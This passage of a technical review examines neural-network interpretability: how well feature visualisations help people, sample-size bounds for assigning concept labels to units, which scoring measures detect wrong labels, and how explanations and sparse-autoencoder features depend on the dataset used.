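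They compared the angles with the results of an earlier experiment, in which people used visualisations to distinguish photographs that strongly activated a unit from those that barely activated it. For the first few steps, smaller angles went with higher human scores (a Spearman correlation of −0.36, p = .001), but the relationship weakened as they included more of the path. A more global measure, the distance between the path and a straight line from its start to its end, had no detectable relationship with the human scores (0.02, p = .86).

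This is weak evidence that linearity helps, and Geirhos and colleagues call it "very preliminary". A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the ranks. They looked at many path lengths, so a low p-value for the most favourable ones is weaker evidence than one for a length chosen in advance. The correlation could also be due to something else, such as the layer a unit is in, if units in some layers are both more linear and easier to recognise.

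Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the units meet the theorems' assumptions. The angles describe each unit only near photographs that already activate it strongly. The extreme inputs are also not enough to recover even a perfectly affine unit if it has many inputs. If linearity helps people, it may be because small changes to an image then have more predictable effects.

### How well can people predict a unit's behaviour?

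Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to pick which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. Visualisations helped them do better than chance, but natural photographs that strongly activated the unit helped more. Experts did no better than lay people. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with participants recruited online, and natural photographs again helped more.

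These results don't contradict the theorems, because the task uses photographs on which very different units can agree. For example, if the photographs are at x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, the activation of both late and early, the two units with the same summary, is 0 for the first photograph and 1 for the second. A participant who picks the second is therefore right for either unit. The experiment left out cases like x = 0.5, where the units differ most.

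The experiments give some evidence that people's assumptions fit the units in InceptionV1, at least for telling very high activations from very low ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried a more difficult task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. To do this reliably, they needed to know which part of the photograph the unit was responding to, and visualisations are supposed to be particularly good at showing this.

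The experiment had five groups of 50 online participants. The group with no reference images was right 60 ± 3 per cent of the time (margins are two standard errors), and the group that saw nine visualisations of the unit was right 67 ± 4 per cent of the time (the abstract gives 68). The other three groups saw natural photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. They were right between 66 and 67 per cent of the time, so visualisations had no significant advantage over any of these alternatives.

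Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people could sometimes tell from the photograph alone which part mattered, perhaps by assuming that the unit responded to the main object. The visualisations added about 7 correct answers per 100. Zimmermann and colleagues chose images that made the task as clear as possible, so the benefit could well be smaller for ordinary photographs.

### Adding knowledge of natural images

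Newer methods try to make visualisations more like photographs by adding information about photographs to the search. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) adds relatively little. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues found that standard visualisations of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, contain far more fine detail than photographs. Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and lets the optimiser change only the phases.

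In a test of MACO, 174 people did a version of the task in which part of a photograph is hidden. The units came from the output layers of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO's images chose correctly more often than those who saw visualisations made with the standard 2017 method, which were not significantly better than no visualisation. The vision transformer was harder to interpret than the other two.

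*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses more information. It adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of about 50 reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. The references are photographs of the class if the unit stands for one, or the pieces of photographs that activate the unit most if it is hidden.

The method compares the activations in each channel with those of the references by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 9 at three positions in the synthetic image, and the references have average activations of 0, 1 and 4 when sorted from lowest to highest. Matching by rank gives the 9 a target of 4, the 5 a target of 1 and the 1 a target of 0. The optimiser changes the image to reduce the average squared difference from these targets, which here is (25 + 16 + 1)/3 = 14. A picture covered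 in repeated eyes scores badly because it has far more high activations in the channel for eyes than a photograph does. However, the targets don't depend on where each feature appears in the references, and Görgün and colleagues report that their images often get complicated spatial arrangements wrong.

For hidden units, they also weight each earlier activation by its estimated contribution to the unit's response. If a unit detects birds' beaks and the references all contain grass, the weighting should keep grass from appearing in the picture.

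One of their tests used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP picked the right class from all the ImageNet classes.

| Network | Photographs | Standard method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
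| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those of the other methods, including on two vision transformers, but a recognisable image does not necessarily explain the unit. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs, which suggests that the score partly measures how typical a picture is of its class.

The quality of the visualisations depends on the reference images. CLIP correctly classified 57.6 per cent of ResNet50's visualisations with 5 references per class, 66.6 per cent with 50 and 65.7 per cent with 100, so going beyond about 50 brought no benefit. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent, but ResNet50 still put 99.93 per cent of these worse visualisations in the right class. A network's own classification of a visualisation is therefore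 a poor test of whether the references were suitable.

Hidden units are a harder case, because nobody knows in advance what they detect. For 90 hidden units in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's visualisations with the 50 photographs that activated it most. A randomly chosen VITAL visualisation activated the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs about 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 26 per cent for MACO and 31 per cent for the standard method, although both try to maximise activation. The theorems assume that the observer has the exact maximum, but in these tests the optimiser often produced images that activated the unit less than its top photographs did.

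References can also help with units that respond to several things. Channel 485 in ResNet50 responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. Görgün and colleagues grouped the pieces of photographs that activated it and made a separate picture for each group. This method can reveal a second meaning only if the collected pieces include examples of it.

In a study based on the task with hidden patches, 42 people were right about hidden units 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the standard method. For class units the figures were 100, 93 and 90 per cent. The class-unit percentages fit 42 answers per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO there is probably three answers. The study covered only four class units and nine hidden ones. Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who saw no visualisations, so the study doesn't show how much the visualisations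 helped.

### What the extra knowledge costs

Some methods use a complete image generator. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a search for a text prompt that leads Stable Diffusion, a pretrained generator, to produce an image that activates the chosen unit. The results look realistic because the generator was trained on photographs. But Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues object to learned generators because it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. If a picture for the cat unit includes a sofa, the unit may respond to sofas, or the generator may tend to put cats on sofas.

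Fel and colleagues also found a trade-off between realism and activation. They measured how far visualisations of a vision transformer were from photographs of the same class. Removing MACO's random crops, its added noise and its transparency mask raised this distance from 572 to 707, but also more than doubled the target unit's activation, from 5.1 to 11.7. They note that a visualisation may need to look unlike a photograph to reveal that a unit relies on something irrelevant.

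Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this trade-off mathematically. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. They look for the distribution that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a required average activation. The answer is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β controls how strongly the distribution favours images that activate the unit. Suppose that 10 per cent of natural images show cats, with an activation of 1, and the rest have an activation of 0. With β = 0, 10 per cent of the images drawn from q show cats. With β = 2 the share is 45 per cent, and with β = 5 it is 94 per cent.

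Any image with zero probability under p also has zero probability under q, however large β is. If p contains no fur coats, this method can't reveal that the cat unit also responds to them. An auditor worried about unusual inputs would need another method. Zhou and colleagues argue that MACO and VITAL still produce images that don't match the distribution of natural images.

### Do the newer methods pass the check?

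Görgün and colleagues did not test whether VITAL's images activate the same earlier units as photographs. The images would probably score better than standard visualisations, because the method optimises activations in earlier layers to be more like those of photographs. A good score would therefore be less informative, since it would partly confirm that the optimisation had worked, and the cow in the field could still pass the test.

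Fel and colleagues report a related measure, the distance between a visualisation and photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. For a standard vision transformer, the distance was 1,097 with MACO and 1,817 with the standard method, and MACO also did better on the two other networks they tested. Without distances for photographs of the same and different classes, these figures can't be converted into the score that Geirhos and colleagues used.

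No replication of the original check on current architectures appears to have been published by October 2026, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The closest evidence from newer networks concerns attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter for a particular output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that maps optimised without constraints could make a network assign a completely black image to the target class. This happened in 97.1 per cent of cases for ResNet50, 99.5 per cent for the vision transformer DeiT-Small and 100 per cent for ConvNeXt-T. A constrained version reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent for all three. So optimisation can still get the desired output from these networks without the evidence that normally produces it, although this doesn't tell us how their feature visualisations would score.

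*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualisation to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, every run produced something like a face, but the run with the highest activation did not produce the clearest one. The paper recommends inspecting the results of several runs instead of automatically keeping the one with the highest activation. This makes the pictures easier to read, but whoever chooses them needs some idea of what the unit is supposed to detect.

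## How many inputs must be examined before a concept label can be trusted?

Labelling methods such as Network Dissection name what a unit detects by choosing the label that scores best on a probing dataset. If the dataset is small, a wrong label may get the highest score by chance. Yan and colleagues work out how large the dataset must be to make this unlikely.

### Labelling as learning in reverse

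In ordinary machine learning, people supply the labels and a program searches for a network whose outputs match them. Researchers who label a unit already have the network and search for a label that matches the unit. Both searches find the best match on a sample of inputs, and people rely on that match to hold for other inputs. Learning theory has formulas for how far performance on a sample can differ from performance in general, and Yan and colleagues adapt them to units.

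Let sim(f, c) be the true similarity between unit f and concept c, meaning how well they agree across the whole source of inputs. Let est(f, c) be the similarity on the probing dataset. Suppose that, for any single label, the probability that the estimate is off by more than r(δ) is at most δ. Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|est(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every label c in the concept set C,

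where |C| is the number of labels. Dividing δ by |C| allows for the fact that each label is another chance for a misleading score. If each of 1,000 labels has at most a 0.005 per cent chance of a large error, the chance that any of them has one is at most 5 per cent.

Corollary 3.2 concerns the label with the highest score on the probing dataset, ĉ. If c* is the label with the highest true similarity, then with the same probability

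sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r(δ/|C|).

The bound has a factor of 2 because the score measured on the dataset may be too high by r for ĉ and too low by r for c*, so ĉ can be chosen even if its true score is 2r lower.

Yan and colleagues list three assumptions: the concept set is finite, the similarity measure stays between 0 and 1, and the inputs are drawn independently from the source the explanation is about. The last is harder to satisfy than it may seem, because a thousand frames from one video, or a thousand tokens from one article, resemble each other too much to count as a thousand independent inputs.

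### An example with 1,000 labels

The simplest measure is accuracy. Researchers first mark each activation as high ("active") or not, then count the share of inputs on which the unit is active and the concept present, or neither. With n inputs, the rate is

r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 labels and 95 per cent confidence, δ/|C| is 0.00005 and ln(2/0.00005) is about 10.6. Estimating every label's accuracy to within 0.05 takes 10.6 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 2,120, inputs. To guarantee that the chosen label's accuracy is within 0.05 of the best label's, the margin of error r on each estimate must be 0.025, which takes about 8,480 inputs.

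The number of inputs needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the concept set. Estimating the accuracy of one label to within 0.05 takes 738 inputs, and doing so for 20,000 labels takes about 2,720. A concept set containing every ten-word sequence from a 20,000-word vocabulary would need about 20,500. The theorem can therefore cover descriptions of limited length written by a language model.

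A researcher can also choose a label on one dataset and test it on another, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. Because this tests only one label, 738 new inputs are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 0.05, however many labels the researcher considered first. The test doesn't show whether some other label would have been better.

These figures are often higher than necessary because the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold for any true accuracy, including values near 0.5, where estimates vary most. If the true accuracy of a single label is 0.95, the usual normal approximation gives about 73 inputs instead of 738.

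### Rare concepts

Other measures need many more inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simple meaning that *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives for classifiers in general. For a unit, it is the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher activation than a random input without it. If ρ is the share of inputs with the concept, the rate is

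r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ).

When ρ is 0.001, estimating AUROC within 0.05 for 1,000 labels takes about 2.1 million inputs.

Yan and colleagues treat each of the other three measures as accuracy on part of the dataset, so its rate has the same form as the rate for accuracy, with n replaced by the number of inputs in that part.

- Recall is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit, so only inputs with the concept count.
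- Precision is the share of inputs activating the unit that contain the concept, so only those that activate the unit count.
- For intersection over union (IoU), inputs count if they activate the unit, contain the concept or do both.

The published table of rates defines these numbers as fractions of the dataset, but the derivation in the appendix shows that they must be counts.

The next table applies the formulas to two cases that Yan and colleagues simulated. In both, the unit is active on 5 per cent of inputs. The common concept is present in 5 per cent of inputs, and 3 per cent of inputs both contain the concept and activate the unit. The rare concept is present in 0.1 per cent of inputs, and 0.09 per cent both contain it and activate the unit. Each entry is the approximate number of inputs needed to estimate 1,000 such labels within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence.

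| Measure | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,120 | 2,120 |
| AUROC | 44,600 | 2,120,000 |
| Recall | 42,400 | 2,120,000 |
| Precision | 42,400 | 42,400 |
| IoU | 30,300 | 42,300 |

The rarest concept in a set determines how many inputs are needed to measure AUROC and recall for every concept in it, because a small dataset may contain no examples of a rare concept. If a concept appears in one in 1,000 inputs on average, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples of it, and AUROC is then undefined.

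For both a common concept and a rare one, Yan and colleagues drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the 95th percentile of the error. Accuracy had the smallest error for both concepts. AUROC came second for the common concept, but for the rare one AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. In another simulation, with 1,000 labels each present in 0.01 to 10 per cent of inputs, the gap between the chosen label and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as expected from the theory.

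Labelling methods often define "active" relative to the dataset, for example as the top 5 per cent of activations. Whether one input counts as active then depends on the others, so the outcomes aren't fully independent. *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds* (2020) handles the same problem in classifiers with McDiarmid's inequality, which allows this dependence if changing one input can alter the result only slightly.

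### A precise estimate of the wrong thing

Accuracy takes the fewest inputs to estimate, but it is almost uninformative for the rare concept. In that simulation, the unit is active on 500 of 10,000 inputs and the concept is present in 10, with 9 inputs in both groups. The unit and the concept agree on those 9 inputs and on the 9,499 in neither group, so accuracy is about 0.95. IoU is 9/501, or about 0.02. Recall is 0.9 because 9 of the 10 inputs with the concept activate the unit, but the concept is absent from about 98 per cent of the inputs that activate it.

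A label that fits no input would have almost the same accuracy, 0.95, because the unit is inactive on 95 per cent of inputs. No label can have an accuracy above 1, so this empty label is within 0.05 of the best. The guarantee that took 8,480 inputs is therefore worthless for this unit, because the empty label also satisfies it and can be chosen without examining any inputs.

The margin of error must also be small enough for the measure being used. Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so an error of 0.05 could easily cause a non-detector to be classified as a detector. Reducing the margin to 0.01 requires 25 times as many inputs, or about 1.1 million for the rare concept.

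### Which measures can detect a wrong label?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by damaging correct labels, which a useful measure should then score lower. The missing labels test removes the mark from a random half of the inputs marked as having the concept, as if someone had labelled a cat unit "black cats". The extra labels test adds marks to random inputs until the number of marked inputs doubles, as if the label were "animals".

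Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 1,000 cat pictures in a collection of a million. The table shows how the scores change.

| Measure | Correct label | Half the marks removed | Marks doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy barely changes in either test because nearly all the pictures contain no cat and don't activate the unit. Recall and precision each miss one kind of damage, as in the earlier example of six animal pictures. (Oikarinen and colleagues use these two names the other way round, and call this version of AUROC "inverse AUC".)

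Both tests used real units from vision and language models and ideal units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a measure had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units in every version of the tests. Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. F1-score always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Accuracy and Spearman correlation failed both tests. Recall and AUROC failed the missing labels test, and precision failed the extra labels test.

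The usual way to score descriptions of language-model units also fails to penalise many labels that are too broad. To save money, researchers often calculate the correlation on a mixture of strongly activating inputs and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each and found that doubling the number of inputs marked as containing the concept lowered the score for only 60 per cent of real units, compared with 99.9 per cent when they sampled all inputs uniformly. An overly broad label is wrong about inputs where the unit is inactive, and the mixture contains few of those.

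Researchers can oversample the strong inputs without this bias if they then give those inputs proportionally less weight. For example, an input that is 100 times as likely to be sampled should get one-hundredth of the weight. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses this technique, called importance sampling, to choose which inputs to show to human raters. It reports that this reduced cost about thirtyfold compared with uniform sampling, and that a statistical method for combining several raters' opinions reduced the number of ratings a further fivefold.

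Passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose concept they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and checked how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest. On this check, 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by IoU at 0.81, accuracy at 0.72, correlation on the mixed sample at 0.66 and Spearman correlation at only 0.09. They caution that last-layer units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

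Yan and colleagues give no formula for how quickly the error in correlation shrinks as inputs are added, although in their experiments it also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Of the five measures that passed, only IoU has such a formula, which can be converted into one for F1-score. If a unit is active on 5 per cent of inputs, at least 5 per cent of inputs count towards IoU, so it takes up to 170,000 inputs to guarantee that the chosen label's IoU is within 0.05 of the best among 1,000 candidates. With the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the guaranteed margin is about 0.09.

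### How many inputs do researchers use?

Recent work on sparse autoencoders uses far fewer inputs per feature. In *C2R* (2026), a language model describes each of 128 features from 15 samples, and another model uses the description to predict whether the feature will activate on 15 new ones. With 15 test samples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the measured accuracy for a single feature is within about 0.35 of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence.

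*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests each description on four texts that activate the feature and four that don't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so one mistake lowers it from 1 to 0.86. The paper's average over 1,000 features is much more reliable, with a margin of error of about 0.04 if the features are a random sample. That is good enough for comparing autoencoders, but it doesn't justify relying on any particular description.

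Descriptions that are too broad are also hard to detect with only a few inactive texts. Suppose a feature activates on 0.1 per cent of texts, but its description fits 1 per cent, including all those that activate the feature. If the four inactive texts are chosen at random, there is a 96 per cent chance that the description fits none of them and gets a perfect score, despite being ten times too broad.

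The same problem can affect SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the SAEBench interpretability score as the share of unseen texts for which a language model correctly predicts whether the feature activates. This score measures accuracy, so it depends on the mix of texts. Always predicting "inactive" gets a high score if most of the texts don't activate the feature. If half of them do, the score equals balanced accuracy, which failed the extra labels test.

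Fewer inputs are enough to test whether the excerpts that activate a feature have anything in common. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies such a test to a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. A judge sees four excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, and the paper counts a feature as interpretable if the judge succeeds at least half the time. Even with the smallest number of trials, 24, guessing would reach that level at most once in 1,000 attempts. Passing is therefore good evidence that the excerpts share some property, but it doesn't show that a particular label describes that property correctly.

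### Would another dataset give the same label?

A researcher with only one probing dataset can get some idea of how stable a label is by resampling the dataset. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that draws inputs at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some inputs therefore appear several times and others not at all. Yan and colleagues make 100 such datasets, run the labelling method on each and count how often it assigns each label.

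They then build a prediction set by adding labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If "dog" is the label in 70 runs, "cat" in 20, "pet" in 8 and "sofa" in 2, the set is "dog", "cat" and "pet". For CLIP-Dissect, a labelling method based on CLIP, the 100 runs took about 30 per cent longer than one, because the networks process each image only once.

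Yan and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on three networks. The table gives the average share of runs that produced the most frequent label, followed by the average number of labels needed to account for 90 per cent of runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.9%, 3.11 labels | 79.2%, 2.08 labels |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2%, 5.93 labels | 91.3%, 1.34 labels |
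| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7%, 5.61 labels | 27.8%, 6.99 labels |

For ResNet50, the most common label was not chosen in about a third of CLIP-Dissect's runs and a fifth of Network Dissection's. Someone who ran either method only once would not have seen this. CLIP-Dissect also tended to choose more abstract labels for ResNet50, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept in the image, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base.

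### The guarantee for prediction sets

Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the prediction set S contains the right label, c*. They assume that c* is in the concept set and that its true similarity exceeds every other label's by at least Δ. If r(p/|C|) = Δ/2, a labelling run on a fresh dataset picks the wrong label with probability at most p. With accuracy as the similarity measure, 1,000 labels and p = 0.05, a lead of Δ = 0.05 again requires 8,480 inputs. If the closest other label is a near-synonym and the lead is only 0.01, the requirement rises to about 212,000.

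Let K be the number of runs and k the number in which the winner belongs to S. The main text gives the bound

P(c* is in S) ≥ sum from i = 0 to K − k − 1 of (K choose i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(K−i).

The appendix gives the same formula with p and 1 − p swapped. With K = 100, k = 95 and p = 0.05, the main text's version guarantees a probability of about 0.44, while the appendix's version guarantees one of practically zero.

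Neither formula can be the intended result. In both, adding labels to S raises k and removes terms from the sum, which weakens the guarantee. But a larger set can't be less likely to contain the right label. If S accounts for all 100 runs, no terms are left and the guarantee is zero.

If c* is not in S, every run whose winner is in S picked a wrong label, so at least k runs went wrong. The probability that S contains c* is therefore at least the probability that no more than k − 1 runs go wrong. For independent runs, the correct bound is the sum in the main text taken up to k − 1. In the example, each run has at most a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, and c* could be missing only if at least 95 of the 100 runs did, so the guaranteed probability is practically 1.

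However, the runs are not independent, because the procedure resamples one dataset 100 times, while the value of p applies to datasets freshly drawn from the source. The dataset of 1,000 inputs in the earlier example has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of a rare concept. If it contains none, neither does any of the 100 resamples, whereas about 63 of 100 fresh datasets would contain at least one. The near-certain guarantee does not hold for the bootstrap. The method still shows how sensitive a label is to the mix of inputs in the dataset, but not to inputs the dataset lacks.

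### What a larger dataset cannot fix

Corollary 3.2 guarantees only that the chosen label is close to the best in the concept set, which may itself be poor. If a unit responds to cats and car fronts and the set contains only "cats" and "cars", no number of inputs will produce the right label. A large dataset helps reveal the problem if the measure is informative, because Theorem 3.1 then ensures that a low score is not due to chance in sampling. The score can still be high when the right label is missing, as with the unit that responds to fur when every furry thing in the source is a cat.

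A richer concept set makes such omissions less likely. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a unit as a weighted combination of concepts, such as 0.9 × cat + 0.7 × car front. Because the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many possible explanations, and Theorem 3.1 does not apply. A researcher would have to round the weights so that it does, or use a more general theorem instead.

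The bounds also assume that the concept labels are correct. When a model such as CLIP labels the pictures that contain cats, using more pictures gives a better estimate of how well the unit's responses match CLIP's labels. If CLIP labels foxes as cats, a unit that responds to both animals may get a high score for "cats".

The guarantees hold only for inputs from the same source as the probing inputs, so even testing a label on a million photographs of household pets puts no limit on its error in street scenes.

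## How much must be known about the data?

Examining more inputs does not help if they come from the wrong source. For the unit g, which responds to cats and car fronts, the label "cats" has an average error of 0.0008 when one picture in a thousand shows a car front. When the pictures are street scenes and half of them show a car front, the average error is 0.4. Testing the label on another million pictures from the original source would just give 0.0008 again.

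Knowing how the two sources differ would help more. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in the new source as in the old one, then

average error in the new source ≤ w × average error in the old source,

because the contribution of each kind of input grows by a factor of at most w. In the example, car fronts are 500 times as common, and 500 × 0.0008 is 0.4. An investigator who knows only that w is at most 10, and wants an error below 0.05 in use, has to show that the error in the probing source is below 0.005. A margin ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many inputs. If the old source contains no car fronts at all, no value of w is large enough.

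### One neuron, four collections of sentences

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much an explanation can change with the source of the data. They gave 624,712 sentences to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded 768 activations in the last layer, at a marker whose activations serve as a summary of the sentence.

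On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

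To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, others the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction in activation space, and others sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

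| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections, though this average comes from only five to eight sets of neuron sentences per collection. The top sentences for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of neurons, formed patterns as often as those for single neurons did, even though nobody would expect a random direction to have a meaning of its own. A pattern in ten top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects what those sentences have in common.

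Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the collections occupy such different parts of BERT's activation space that a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Second, BERT places sentences on similar subjects close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses may all be farms in one town and holiday cottages in another, though "north" means neither. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

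The 1 per cent of Quora sentences farthest from the others also accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations, and one question about a rap lyric was among the sentences that most strongly activated each of 56 neurons. However, the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these unusual sentences out.

Some neurons do track patterns that hold across collections, but most patterns found in one collection don't extend to the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four collections. Chance would produce about 1.7 per cent in one collection and almost none in all four.

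Features from sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Google's Gemma 2 models, features that indicate whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to other kinds of question.

### When the data also determine the units

A neuron stays the same whichever dataset an investigator uses to explain it, but the text used to train a sparse autoencoder affects which features there are to explain.

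Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two autoencoders on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and learned from 400 million tokens, but one used the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other used conversations with chatbots. They then tried to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 features to do this better than the chat autoencoder did with one.

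The problem was hard to detect from standard measures of quality. On chat data, the web-text autoencoder explained 75 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the chat autoencoder explained 81 per cent. The web-text autoencoder's closest feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including words such as "bomb", while the chat autoencoder had a feature for the end of a harmful request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are so rare in web text that the autoencoder doesn't use one of its limited number of features for them. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on chat data with the model from before its chat training rebuilt the direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model. These are preliminary results from one small model, with a single autoencoder for each combination of model and dataset.

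Without repeated runs, it's hard to know how much of a difference between two autoencoders is due to the data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers from which training starts. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. A difference of 32 features to one is probably too large to be caused by the random starting numbers alone, but a moderate difference could be.

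The amount of text also matters, even when it all comes from one source. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared their features with those of a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2.2 to 16.9 and then 28.9 per cent. For another type, it rose from 28 to 47 per cent. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not mean individual features are reproducible. In one pair of moderately similar features, the one from the autoencoder trained on less text responded to medical words, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

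Ghosh and colleagues also tried training on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, rather than at random. In 79 per cent of comparisons, this produced features that a language model could describe more accurately. But the chosen activations were 19 to 29 per cent stronger than average for Gemma-2-2B, and the autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately. Features can therefore become easier to describe because the training sample is less representative.

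Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for why autoencoders trained on different text overlap only partly. They assume that a model builds every activation vector from a few "atomic" features out of a very large stock. They prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder approximately recovers the atomic features most prevalent in its training text, and that a larger autoencoder also recovers less prevalent ones. If "cat" is the 50th most prevalent atomic feature in posts about pets and the 40,000th in legal documents, an autoencoder with 4,000 features should recover it only when trained on the posts, while one with 131,000 features should recover it when trained on either.

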